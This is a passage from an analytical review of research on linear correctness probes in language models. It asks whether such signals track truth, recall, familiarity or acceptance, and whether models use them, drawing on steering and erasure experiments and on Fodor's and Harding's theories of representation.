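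Levinstein and Herrmann also tried Burns and colleagues' label-free method, which requires the scores for a sentence and its negation to add up to 1, on plain pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". Its accuracy was only 50 to 57 percent, although the scores for each pair added up to almost exactly 1. At the last layer, the probe gave sentences without a negation an average score of 0.968 and sentences with one an average of 0.035. It was detecting the word "not", despite a correction that Burns and colleagues included to prevent this.

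Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that no amount of coherence could isolate truth, because for any property P, the probability that a sentence is true and has P and the probability that it is not both true and P also add up to 1. This skips a step, because the method compares the score of a sentence with the score of its negation. If a sentence is true but few people believe it, then neither the sentence nor its negation is both true and commonly believed, and the two scores add up to 0. But their argument does work for the property *most people believe it*. If most people have an opinion, they believe either the sentence or its negation, so a detector of majority opinion would satisfy the method perfectly.

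Arithmetic partly avoids this problem, because a computer can supply the labels and there is no common opinion about whether (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13.

### From cities to sums and counting

Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on one-step equations such as "37 + 15 = 52" and tested it on sentences about cities. At layer 25, its average AUC was 0.96 on plain, negated and conjoined sentences, and it rose to 1.0 when the prompt asked whether the statement was correct. Sentence form and the fame of the city can hardly explain this transfer, because the equations contain no cities. Popular belief is also unlikely to explain it. This is probably the best evidence so far that "correctness" describes a direction in a language model better than any narrower term.

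The same study found that probes transferred poorly from short versions of a task to longer ones. One task used sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe that Poulis and colleagues trained on this task reached 0.82. A probe trained on two-city lists, which the model can solve by comparing two facts, reached only 0.57 on lists of five, and performance began to fall at lists of three. In arithmetic, probes trained on one-step equations did much worse on two-step equations and worse still on three-step ones. Training on two steps gave less than 0.65 on three.

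This failure may only show that the model cannot count through the list. In that case, it has no verdict for a probe to read, and the failure is not evidence about what the direction represents elsewhere. A person who cannot do long division may still have the concept of a correct answer. Poulis and colleagues reply that a probe can reach 0.82 on the lists of five, so some information about correctness is there, in a form that the other probe does not pick up. That is a fair reply, but they did not measure how often the models judged these sentences correctly, and longer sentences also differ in other ways. The 0.82 probe may also rely on a feature peculiar to such lists.

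Prompts matter as well. For simple facts, probes trained on bare sentences lost much of their accuracy at some layers when the same sentences came after "Is the following correct?" Probes trained with and without that prompt also pointed in nearly perpendicular directions, but this is weaker evidence of a difference. Almost any two directions in a 4,096-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, and perpendicular directions can still give similar rankings if the activations vary along both together. Earlier work reports similar problems. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites a finding by Orgad and colleagues that truthfulness signals transfer poorly between datasets, and *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) notes that a probe trained on plain factual sentences can perform poorly in chats.

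### Recall or truth

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) challenges the idea of a correctness signal most directly. It argues that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, and that this looks like correctness only because recall usually gives the right answer. For example, a model may say that Brenda Johnston was born in Portland when it knows nothing about her. It may also say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, despite knowing a great deal about him, because his name so often occurs near the city's. Both answers are wrong, but the second comes from the same kind of process as a correct one.

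To test this, Cheang and colleagues asked LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 to complete 12,293 sentences about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. They classed correct answers as *factual associations* and divided the errors by how much each depended on the person's name. To measure this dependence, they blocked attention from the name's tokens, so that information about the person could not reach the point where the model produces its answer. They then measured how far the probabilities of the possible next tokens shifted, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. Errors with a larger shift than the average for correct answers counted as *associated hallucinations*, and those with a smaller shift as *unassociated hallucinations*. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

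They then tested how well five methods could separate correct answers from each kind of error in LLaMA:

| What the method reads | AUC, correct against associated errors | AUC, correct against unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Activation at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
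| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The paper summarises these results as 0.48 to 0.69 for associated errors and 0.86 to 0.93 for the rest. The low end of each range comes from the model's output probability and Wikipedia page views, which are not internal states. The three internal methods scored 0.58 to 0.69 for associated errors and 0.91 to 0.93 for the rest. Mistral showed a similar contrast, with 0.63 and 0.92 for the last token.

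Other measurements support this finding. From the middle layers onward, last-token activations for correct answers and associated errors spread out in similar ways, while those for unassociated errors stayed in a tighter cluster. Cheang and colleagues also trained LLaMA itself to refuse questions it would get wrong. After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82 percent of new questions that led to such errors, 28 percent of those that led to associated errors, and 29.5 percent of those it had been answering correctly. After training on associated errors, it refused only 33 percent of new questions that led to them. Weak probes are therefore less likely to explain the results, since here the model itself was trained to make the distinction.

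The result casts doubt on many earlier AUCs. Of LLaMA's 8,787 errors, 84 percent were unassociated. A pure recall detector that scored 0.93 against those errors and 0.5, no better than guessing, against the associated ones would have an AUC of about 0.86 on all errors together (0.84 × 0.93 + 0.16 × 0.5). A detector that scored the same on the unassociated errors but 0.69 on the associated ones would reach 0.89, so an ordinary test set would barely distinguish the two.

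The way Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors makes it hard to tell whether the activations reflect recall rather than truth. They classed an error as associated if it depended on the name at least as strongly as an average correct answer does, and then found that these errors were internally similar to correct answers. They acknowledge that this sorting makes the attention results unsurprising, but point out that changing the activations at the name or at the last token showed the same similarity. However, blocking attention from the name changes what reaches the last token, so the two measurements are not very independent.

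The sorting could also explain the modest success of the internal methods on associated errors. Every associated error lies above the threshold, while many correct answers lie below it. If half of the correct answers lie below it, a probe that measured the strength of the dependence perfectly and treated strong dependence as a sign of error would reach an AUC of 0.75 without detecting correctness. An AUC of 0.69 is therefore weak evidence for a residual correctness signal.

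The most important addition to the study would be a fourth class for correct answers that depend little on the name. Some of the correct answers must be of this kind, such as lucky guesses at the father of someone obscure. They should look like unassociated errors if the signal tracks recall, and like other correct answers if it tracks correctness. The study put all correct answers in one class, so the published AUCs cannot distinguish these predictions.

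Cheang and colleagues' probes also read the model's activations before it had written an answer. Gekhman and colleagues' probe, which read finished answers, marked "BMW" as wrong for the Volvo B58, although the name B58 is strongly associated with BMW. One example is weak evidence, but if Cheang and colleagues are right, a probe should miss this kind of error. Their conclusion is well supported for activations at the end of a question, in two fairly small models asked about family relations and birthdays. It may not extend to a model reading a finished answer.

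Associations can mislead people too. The paper gives "Obama studied in Chicago" as an example of a correct answer, but he taught law there and studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

A probe that detects truth should not confidently classify a sentence as true or false if the model can't assign it a truth value. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested this in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, using sentences with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They adjusted the probes on separate data so that each could classify a sentence as true, false or neither. Across 16 models, probes trained only on true and false sentences still often confidently classified the sentences with invented names as true or false. These probes also produced confident classifications at words like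 "the", "city" and "of", before the sentence contained a claim.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad then trained separate probes for true, false and neither, which could use any token in the sentence. These did better, including on topics outside their training data. They found that the directions for "true" and "false" were not opposites, and infer that models do not encode truth and falsehood symmetrically. They measured how many independent directions the pair spans, on a scale from 1 for exact opposites to 2, and got 1.93. But including a third class makes a result like this likely. If three groups of activations form an equilateral triangle, the directions that separate each group from the other two are 120 degrees apart, which also gives 1.93 on the usual definition of the measure. So the figure is consistent with a model that has three evenly spaced groups and treats truth and falsehood symmetrically.

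Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also use "neither" in a special sense, to mean that what the model has learned doesn't sufficiently support either the sentence or its negation. By that definition, a sentence about a real but obscure village would be neither true nor false for a model whose training data never mentioned the village, even though the sentence is in fact one or the other. The three-way probe therefore targets the model's support for a statement. And since all the "neither" sentences contain made-up names, the probe may be detecting unfamiliar names. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge a similar limitation when they say that these stand-ins need further validation.

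Fiction helps separate unfamiliarity from the lack of a truth value, because a fictional place such as Bikini Bottom can be familiar without existing. In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else. They then relabelled one group of those other statements as true, retrained the probe on the same activations, and counted how many of its classifications changed. They call resistance to such changes representational stability.

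| Statements relabelled as true | City locations | Medical uses | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| About invented names | 5% | 12% | 41% |
| From well-known fiction | 1% | 1% | 9% |
| Random activations | 3% | 4% | 7% |

Changing the labels changes any classifier, so the contrast between the rows matters more than the size of the numbers. Activations for the invented sentences lay close to those for true and false ones. The average distance from true statements about cities was 0.58 for invented cities, compared with 0.40 for false statements and 2.28 for fictional ones. Labeling the invented sentences true therefore moves the boundary through the region where true and false statements meet, whereas fictional statements are far enough away to be relabeled without disturbing that region.

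Dies and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity. Fiction's distinct style could also contribute, but it is probably not the whole explanation, because cities had the smallest difference in spelling patterns and the largest distance between activations. The finding counts against the simplest familiarity account, under which a famous fictional city should look like a famous real one. It also shows how much the "truth direction" can depend on how a researcher treats sentences that are neither true nor false. For word definitions, that decision alone changed two in five verdicts.

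### What people used to believe

A model learns from text by people who believed many different things, so the signal might track what is widely accepted. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* tested this with falsehoods from the past. For each of 15 characters, including Darwin, the researchers wrote 120 false statements the character would probably have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Both groups are false, so a signal that tracks only truth should be about the same for both.

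The direction that separates the two groups is nearly perpendicular to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003, but so are most random directions in a space that large. The scores from Llama 3.3 70B are more informative. On their scale, 0 is the average for ordinary false statements and 1 is the average for ordinary true ones. After the model was trained to speak as a character, falsehoods that the character would have accepted scored 0.43 on average, and truths that the character would have accepted scored 0.86. The training added only 0.05 to the falsehoods' score, so they must have scored about 0.38 before it.

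A model can thus learn to say that the aether exists while its truth signal barely moves, which counts against the idea that the signal tracks whatever the model is about to say. But the probe scored discredited beliefs at 0.38, more than a third of the way from ordinary falsehoods to truths. Perhaps the signal partly tracks acceptance, or perhaps these beliefs are more plausible than the falsehoods that set the bottom of the scale. The researchers allow that their probes may track coherence or likelihood.

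Fine-tuning that made the model broadly malicious moved the signal further, raising it by 0.28 on falsehoods that denied or excused historical atrocities. The history had not changed, so the signal depends on what the model has come to accept. It can still be about truth, just as people's beliefs about history are still about history after propaganda changes them.

### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's solution to the disjunction problem starts from the thought that mistakes depend on correct uses. A fox can cause the symbol for dogs only because dogs cause it and foxes look like dogs. If dogs stopped causing the symbol, foxes would stop too. But if foxes stopped causing it, because the person had learned to tell them apart, dogs would go on doing so. The dependence runs one way, so the symbol means *dog*. Writing "X" for the symbol and X for what it means, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy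 gives three conditions that together suffice:

1. It is a law that Xs cause "X"s.
2. If anything that is not an X causes "X"s, its doing so depends asymmetrically on Xs causing them.
3. The dependence holds at a single time and is not a matter of what led to what in the past.

The last condition deals with cases like Pavlov's. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so earlier, but this history doesn't make salivation mean *food*.

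Fodor's theory suggests a test, though nobody seems to have applied the theory directly to these experiments. For a rival such as recall, the test is whether recall raises the signal only because correctness does, or the reverse. The negation results come close to an answer for a different rival, which is whether the city and country in a sentence match. In early layers, true sentences raise the signal when the city and country match, but "Paris is not in Australia", which is true without a match, does not. Truth therefore affects the signal only through the match, so the signal is about the match. In middle layers, true negations raise the signal without a match, and false negations no longer raise it even when they contain one. This is the pattern we would expect if the signal there were about truth.

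When the test is applied to Cheang and colleagues' results, it gives less support to the view that the signal means *correct*. Recall seems to raise the signal whether or not the answer is right. If correct answers without recall fail to raise it, then the signal's link to correctness depends on its link to recall, and by Fodor's conditions the signal means something like *recalled*.

However, that argument may prove too much. A person sees a dog only through a pattern of light on the retina. If that pattern stopped causing the symbol for dogs, dogs would stop causing it too, but the pattern would still cause it even if dogs came to look different. By the same conditions, the symbol should mean the retinal pattern rather than dogs. The distality problem is to explain why a symbol means the distant object rather than an intermediary like this one. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*,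 call the demand that a theory solve the disjunction and distality problems together "the hard problem". Likewise, a model can respond to an answer only through some internal process, so the signal could be about correctness even if it responds to correctness by way of recall.

The usual argument that a concept tracks dogs rather than the retinal pattern they produce is that people recognise dogs by sight, by barking and by smell, and the dog is what these routes have in common. This argument fits Fodor's conditions badly, because no single law then underlies all the others, but it is a good guide to evidence. If the signal responded to correct answers only when the model recalled them, recall would be the simpler description of what it tracks. If it also responded to correct sums, which the model computes, and to answers the model had checked against a passage, correctness might be all that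 the cases had in common. The transfer from equations to cities therefore matters more than another high score on cities would.

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa raised a further objection to Fodor in 1994, which is that a microelectrode could produce any brain event directly, and this would not depend on dogs. The case is somewhat fanciful for brains but routine for language models, since researchers can add any direction to an activation. Taken strictly, the second condition would then fail for every activation in every model. Adams and Aizawa also discuss things that a thinker cannot tell apart. Jadeite and nephrite are different minerals that people once took for a single substance, jade. If either stopped causing the symbol for jade, so would the other, so the dependence is symmetrical and the theory assigns neither as the meaning. Correctness and *what reliable text says* may be related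 in the same way for a model that learns only from text.

Critics also ask why uses of the symbol caused by foxes should depend on uses caused by dogs. The natural answer, that the symbol means *dog* and people confuse foxes with dogs, assumes the meaning the theory was supposed to explain. Causal theories in general also have trouble with logic and mathematics. Dogs, marks on a page and the steps of a calculation can all cause things, but it is much less clear how the correctness of "37 + 15 = 52" could.

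So Fodor's theory is more useful for designing experiments than for defining content. Under theories that appeal to a state's function, the signal is instead about whatever its function is to indicate.

### What would make "correctness" the best description

No signal in a model could match correctness perfectly, because the model lacks information about many things and no part of it can contain more information than the whole. The fair test is whether the signal fails where the model lacks the relevant information, or where correctness differs from some other property the signal might be tracking.

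An experiment could test whether a signal tracks correctness or only familiarity or association. Suppose a model's signal is high for the false sentence "Obama was born in Chicago". A researcher adds a reliable passage to the prompt saying that he was born in Honolulu. This doesn't change how famous the name is, how strongly it is associated with Chicago, or the form of the sentence. If the signal now falls for "Chicago" and rises for "Honolulu", its earlier failure came from missing information. If it doesn't change, familiarity or association describes it better. The experiment would need a control in which the passage mentions Honolulu without saying that he was born there, since a probe might otherwise respond to the repeated word.

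The signal should also be high for correct answers that the model reaches without recall, and low for well-known errors. One fixed direction should meet all these requirements, because researchers who fit a new probe for each task may find a different property each time and give them all the same name. *The Truth Was Never Gone* recommends scoring a single frozen direction in every condition and reporting its scores alongside those of the refitted probes.

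By these standards, "correctness" is a reasonable description of some middle-layer directions when a model reads simple statements. For what probes find at the end of a question, "likely to know this" fits the evidence better. Even the directions found with simple statements might instead track how strongly what the model has learned supports the statement. Support and truth differ only when the model is misinformed, and in those cases the signal would be wrong if it represents truth but right if it represents support. The same is true of a person who sincerely says that something is true on the basis of bad evidence. Nobody concludes that her word "true" means "supported by my evidence", but the reason cannot be that her judgements correlate better with the truth than with her evidence.

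## Whether the model uses the signal

In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) uses the example of a map of Toronto to show why carrying information isn't enough for representation. The map carries information about the city's streets and about the ink the factory had in stock when it printed the map. But it represents only the streets, because a driver who follows the map turns left or right depending on where its lines run, and nothing the driver does depends on the factory's ink.

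Most theories of representation therefore include the use condition. The philosopher Nicholas Shea describes a family of theories in which representations are internal items that correlate with the world or mirror it, and that interact in internal processes to perform some task. The main reason for the condition is that people attribute representations to explain what a system does, and a state that doesn't affect the system's behaviour can't explain any of it. Use also gives representation a direction, which mutual information lacks because it is symmetric. A map of Toronto and the city itself carry information about each other, but the map represents the city because people use it to get around.

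### What counts as use

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) gives the most detailed proposal for testing whether a language model uses a signal. Harding divides the model at some activation, so that the earlier layers produce the activation and the later layers take it as input. On this account, a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the later layers use that information to perform some task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property.

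To test for use, one asks whether the output would get worse if an activation lost its information about the property but kept everything else. Nobody knows how the later layers read an activation, so Harding lets probes stand in for them. The stand-ins are all the accurate probes that are simple enough to resemble what the later layers might do. Let g(h) be the probabilities that such a probe assigns given the activation h, and let a(h) be the activation after researchers have changed it. The change removes information about the property if, for every such probe,

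H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

where H is Shannon's measure of uncertainty. For example, a probe that gave "correct" a probability of 0.99 might now give it 0.6. The change leaves everything else alone if, for every probe g_Y that reads some other property Y,

D(g_Y(h) ‖ g_Y(a(h))) ≈ 0

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical.

Harding also requires the output to get worse "in an expected way". Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99 percent of the time and "are" 1 percent. If researchers remove the information that the subject is singular, the two verbs should end up at about 50 percent each. If the model instead switches to "was", its output may be worse, but it still uses a singular verb, so the intervention has probably disturbed something else.

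Real experiments can only approximate this test, because nobody can try every probe or control for every other property. Harding suggests training several probes and comparing each change with random changes of the same size. Two properties may be so entangled that no change affects one without affecting the other. Harding allows that it may then be indeterminate which one the activation represents.

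Yetman gives four conditions that are together sufficient for a state to represent a feature. The state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Unlike Harding, Yetman doesn't tie representation to a single task, since a map of Toronto should help a driver get from any point in the city to any other. Yetman doesn't tie it to success either. A driver who always lines up the map's compass backwards will reliably get lost, but is still using the map. Similarly, a model told to lie might use a correctness signal to avoid correct answers.

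Losing a signal for grammatical number should affect a model's choice of verb. It is harder to say what a model should do differently when it loses a signal for truth, because we don't know the model's overall algorithm. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), which proposes a similar use condition for beliefs, notes that this algorithm remains opaque.

### Three ways to change an activation

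Suppose an activation has only two numbers, h = (3, 1), and a probe's direction is w = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The score w·h is 2.6, leaving out the probe's constant. Researchers can change this activation in three main ways.

The simplest is to add some amount, α, of the direction, which researchers call steering:

h' = h + αw

With α = 2, the activation becomes (4.2, 2.6) and the score rises to 4.6. A push of the same size in the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6) gives (1.4, 2.2), and the score stays at 2.6. If the first push changes the model's answers and the second does not, the effect comes from the direction of the push and not just from disturbing the activation.

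Steering can show that a direction is able to affect the output, but not that the model normally relies on it, because steering strongly can produce activations that would never otherwise occur. In an experiment Yetman describes, researchers held a pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its original value, and the model began to identify itself as the bridge.

Erasing a direction removes the activation's component along it:

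h' = h − (w·h)w

In the example, this gives (1.44, −1.08), with a score of 0. Every other activation also gets a score of 0, so later layers can no longer get any information from this direction. To erase a subspace, researchers do the same for several perpendicular directions. If the model's answers then get worse, they depended on something in that subspace.

If removing the signal leaves the answers unchanged, the model may still have been using it, because it may have a second copy elsewhere. Yetman compares this to a house set alight by a grease fire and a lightning strike at the same moment. Preventing only one would not have saved the house, although both were causes. Researchers can check for this by rerunning the same input with each copy removed in turn, and then with both removed, if they can find them.

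The third method swaps a component between two runs, A and B:

h' = h_A + (w·h_B − w·h_A)w

Suppose run B contains a wrong answer and has an activation of (−1, 0.5), with a score of −0.2. The swap changes run A's activation to (1.32, −1.24), which has run B's score but is otherwise unchanged. If the output changes to match run B's, the swapped component carried whatever made the two outputs differ. A swap is less artificial than a large push because the model produced the new score itself, though perhaps never with the rest of run A's activation. In a version called distributed alignment search, an algorithm learns which directions flip the result when swapped. It may find directions that the model does not ordinarily use.

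Yetman's best example of a successful intervention involves a small model trained on moves from the board game Othello. Nanda and colleagues changed its activations so that a probe read one square as belonging to the other player. The model then predicted moves that fitted the altered board. Harding's test requires this kind of specific, expected change.

### Steering on popular misconceptions

*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most favourable evidence that models use a correctness signal. It studied 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. Most of its tests used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about popular misconceptions with both correct and incorrect answers. The models read prepared answers rather than writing their own. Since the correct and incorrect answers belonged to the same questions, question difficulty could not distinguish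 them. Probes separated the two with AUCs from 0.80 for GPT-2 to 0.97 for Llama-3.2-3B, while answer length alone gave 0.54.

Cho and colleagues also asked how many dimensions the signal occupies. They compressed each activation to the few directions that varied most with the labels and fitted new probes. For every model, the probes did best with between 2 and 8 directions and got worse with more. GPT-2's AUC fell from 0.758 with 3 directions to 0.621 with 32. However, extra directions can hurt a probe just because it has too few examples to weight them well. In nine of the 11 models, an ordinary probe on the whole activation also scored higher than the best compressed one (0.93 against 0.86 for Gemma-2-2B). So an efficient probe probably needs 2 to 8 dimensions, but these probably don't capture all the information the model has about correctness. Cho and colleagues do not establish what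 any of these dimensions represent.

The signal also transferred poorly. Cho and colleagues trained probes on eight models using only TruthfulQA. The probes had average AUCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other question sets, about science, common sense and fact-checking, and 0.18 to 0.47 on a fourth, HaluEval. A probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, so the model's activations on that set separated right from wrong answers, but along a different direction. Training on several datasets together raised the average AUC on the first three sets to between 0.73 and 0.91 in five models with at least a billion parameters.

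For the steering test, Cho and colleagues added the TruthfulQA direction to Qwen2-7B's activations at every token while it answered 617 new TruthfulQA questions. The model's error rate was 0.56 without steering. Pushing towards "correct" lowered it to 0.52 and pushing the other way raised it to 0.61, a difference of 9.1 percentage points. Pushes of the same size in random directions changed the error rate by only 0.8 points, and a push in a perpendicular direction changed it by 0.3 points.

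The abstract attributes the 9.1 points to six models, but the figure is for Qwen2-7B alone. Across the six, the effect ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 points, or from 4.1 to 9.6 after subtracting the effect of the perpendicular push. The subtraction raised the smallest effect from 2.8 points to at least 4.1, so in that model the perpendicular push must have moved the error rate by at least 1.3 points in the opposite direction, nearly half the size of the original effect.

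The improvement is also smaller than the total difference suggests. Pushing Qwen2-7B towards "correct" corrected about 25 more of the 617 answers than it made wrong. The controls make it unlikely that an arbitrary disturbance would have had the same effect, so the direction does seem to influence what the model writes. But a correct answer to a TruthfulQA question often denies something many people believe, so a direction that made the model more sceptical in general would also lower its error rate. Cho and colleagues did not test whether their interventions worked on other datasets.

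Cho and colleagues' other two interventions provide less evidence about whether the model uses the signal. When they erased the correctness direction in five models, the probes' AUCs fell to between 0.48 and 0.51, and they concluded that the direction is necessary. But this shows only that it is necessary for detecting correctness, since erasing the direction that a probe reads will make the probe fail whether or not the model ever used that direction. To show that the model needed the signal, they would have had to measure whether its answers got worse.

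The study's swaps between correct and incorrect examples have the same problem. They worked best with 1 to 5 dimensions, but success was again measured by how well correctness could be predicted from the activations, not by what the model answered. The study's evidence that models use the signal therefore comes from steering.

### Changes with little benefit

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, measured the model's answers after erasure and found little change. They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions to 14 models, plus two larger ones for comparison. A probe trained to predict one model's successes predicted another's with 66 percent accuracy, only about three points better than always guessing the more common outcome (62.9 percent), but it beat this baseline in 78 of 91 pairs of models.

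Usama and Chang then erased the directions that best predicted correctness, and only 1.5 percent of predictions changed. They describe the signal as "epiphenomenal", meaning a by-product with no real effect on the answer. But this test used only the five problems that all 14 models had solved. If they ran it on every model, it covered 70 predictions, of which about one changed. A second test used 224 problems that at least ten models had solved. Across eight models, an average of 5.5 percent of predictions changed.

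Neither figure is compared with the effect of random erasures, so it is hard to know whether 5.5 percent is more than any small disturbance would cause. The erasure may also have been incomplete. A probe that separates two classes has only one list of weights, so Usama and Chang probably removed a single direction, and other directions could still have carried information about correctness. Harding's test would require that no plausible probe could still recover this information. The problems were also easy for most models, and a model may depend least on any sign of error when a problem is easy.

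Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tried to use such signals to fix mistakes. The study mainly concerns Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice medical questions, and a kind of error Liu calls overthinking, in which the model gets a question right in at least six of ten attempts but reasons its way to a wrong answer in another. A probe distinguished these errors from other errors with 71.6 percent accuracy, while always guessing "other" would have scored 66.7 percent. The abstract reports the 71.6 percent as balanced accuracy, which weights both classes equally, but the balanced figure was 62.3 percent. A different probe separated overthinking from correct answers with 81.5 percent accuracy.

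Liu tested 29 ways of steering with these directions on up to 1,273 new questions, as well as erasing them:

| Change to the activations | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Push away from the type of error detected | −0.2 points |
| Push towards what all correct answers share | −12.1 points |
| Erase the overthinking direction | −3.6 points |
| Erase a random direction (average of ten) | +0.3 points |
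| Adjust with a small trained network | +2.8 points |

None of the targeted pushes reliably improved the model's answers. The pushes did affect the model, changing 38 to 56 percent of its answers in the conditions Liu examined closely. The harmful pushes made at least two correct answers wrong for every wrong answer they corrected, and the model increasingly favoured one answer option. Liu also confirmed that the same code could steer a model's tendency to refuse requests.

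The erasure result favours the use condition more than the study's title suggests. Erasing the overthinking direction made the model's own answers worse by about two standard deviations more than erasing random directions did. Liu gives two explanations that fit equally well. The direction may overlap with others that the model needs to answer medical questions, or the model may need the direction itself to reason correctly. The model uses the signal only if the second explanation is correct. The overlap is large, with 88 percent of the average direction for an error type shared with the other types. This may therefore be one of the cases Harding considers indeterminate.

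Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, avoided some of these problems by training a 3-million-parameter model from scratch on ChainSearch, a task in which the model combines some of six numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. Given 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, it might start with 6 × 75 = 450, then write BACK to return to the earlier state. If it next tries 10 × 50 = 500, it can then subtract 75 to reach the target. Some moves put the target out of reach, and the model can then succeed only by going back. A computer can check at every step whether the target is still within reach, so researchers can label each step and not just the final answer.

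Probes predicted better than chance early on whether the final answer would be right, and their AUC rose to about 0.94 by the end. That last figure is less impressive because by then the text usually shows whether the model has found the target. Nwadike and colleagues built steering directions from the probe's weights, from the difference between average activations, and by optimising a direction to make correct answers more likely. In one set of tests on 256 problems, steering at best corrected five answers and spoiled three or four. One version of probe steering corrected three and spoiled seven. More frequent steering changed more answers, but mostly for the worse.

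### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies report their results. The 9.1 points for Qwen2-7B are the difference between steering in one direction and steering in the other, while Liu and Nwadike and colleagues compare steering with no steering. Compared with no steering, Qwen2-7B improved by about four points. That is still above the 95 percent confidence interval for Liu's main result, which runs from −2.8 to +2.4 points.

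The tasks probably matter more. A model that answers a question about a popular misconception may have both the misconception and the truth available, so a small push could switch it from one to the other. A medical case or a number puzzle takes several steps, and a push towards "correct" doesn't supply a missing step, such as multiplying 10 by 50. This would also explain why Liu's small trained network, which could adjust each activation differently, did slightly better than any fixed push.

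Weak signals could also explain some of the failures. If a probe barely beats guessing, the result of removing what it detected is weak evidence about whether the model uses a better signal elsewhere. This applies to Usama and Chang's results and to some of Liu's, but it doesn't easily explain the failures in ChainSearch, where the probes did well.

All the steering experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters, and ChainSearch used a tiny one. The largest model in any of the four studies, which Usama and Chang used to compare activations, has 72 billion. The results may not carry over to the strongest current models, which have had much more training on problems with checkable answers. Such training can reward a model for noticing and fixing its own mistakes, so a strong model might rely on a correctness signal even if these smaller ones do not. It might also store the signal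 in a form that a single direction doesn't capture.

### Affecting an answer and judging it

Even a large and reliable effect on accuracy would not show how the model uses the signal. Moving the needle of a fuel gauge towards full can make the driver pass a petrol station without stopping, though it adds no fuel to the tank. Similarly, if a model uses a signal as a sign that its answer is correct, then raising the signal on a wrong answer should make the model less likely to check the answer, without correcting it. Lowering the signal on a right answer should make the model check or revise it, add a hedge such as "I'm not sure", or decline to answer.

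On this view, steering in either direction could lower accuracy, because the model would leave some wrong answers alone and revise some right ones. Steering's failure to improve accuracy in medicine and ChainSearch is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the signal this way. The improvement on TruthfulQA is also weak evidence that it does, since a signal that helps the model choose its words could produce that improvement even if the model never used it to judge what it has written.

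ChainSearch comes closest to a direct test, because going back is the right response to a dead end. Steering changed how often the model wrote BACK and how long it searched, but did not consistently improve its reasoning. A more informative test would lower only the signal for "the target is still within reach" when the model is doing well, and check whether it goes back.

Results about declining to answer are easier to mistake for evidence that the model uses the signal. Liu showed that withholding the 40 percent of answers with the lowest probe scores raised accuracy on the rest by 5.5 points, to 72.3 percent. But Liu's procedure withheld those answers after the model had already given them. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found a correlation between probe scores and the model's reply "I don't know". This is closer to what the use condition requires, but the scores and the reply could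 both depend on how familiar the question was.

A better experiment would keep the written answer fixed and replace only the correctness signal with one from another run. If the model uses the signal to judge answers, a low signal should lead it to reconsider a right answer, and a high signal should lead it to stand by a wrong one. Random swaps should have little effect. Following Harding, the experiment should also check that probes for the answer's topic and length, and for the model's confidence, give nearly the same readings before and after the swap.

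This would still not rule out a direction that simply makes the model hedge, which need not represent anything about the answer. Yetman's requirement that a representation support behaviour across many tasks helps distinguish the two. A low correctness signal should lead a model to mark a student's answer wrong, to search again when it is solving a problem, and to choose the low-signal answer when a game requires it to deceive. A direction that only causes hedging would instead produce "I'm not sure" in all three cases.

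## Whether the signal can be wrong

Mistral 7B got A. A. Milne's year of birth wrong by ten years, but the probe that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues had trained to predict correct answers still gave a high score. The model's activations may have misrepresented the answer as correct. Alternatively, they may not have represented correctness at all. Perhaps they represented only that Milne is famous, which is true, and the researchers mislabeled the signal.

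A state is a representation only if it can be wrong, so it matters which explanation is right. In the worked example of 1,000 answers, the probe labelled 100 incorrect answers "right" and 90 correct ones "wrong". If the state behind those labels means *correct*, it was wrong 190 times, but if it means *strongly recalled*, it may never have been wrong. Because of the disjunction problem, correlation can't settle which explanation is right. A researcher who always chose the property that correlates best with the state would be choosing the meaning that gives it the fewest errors.

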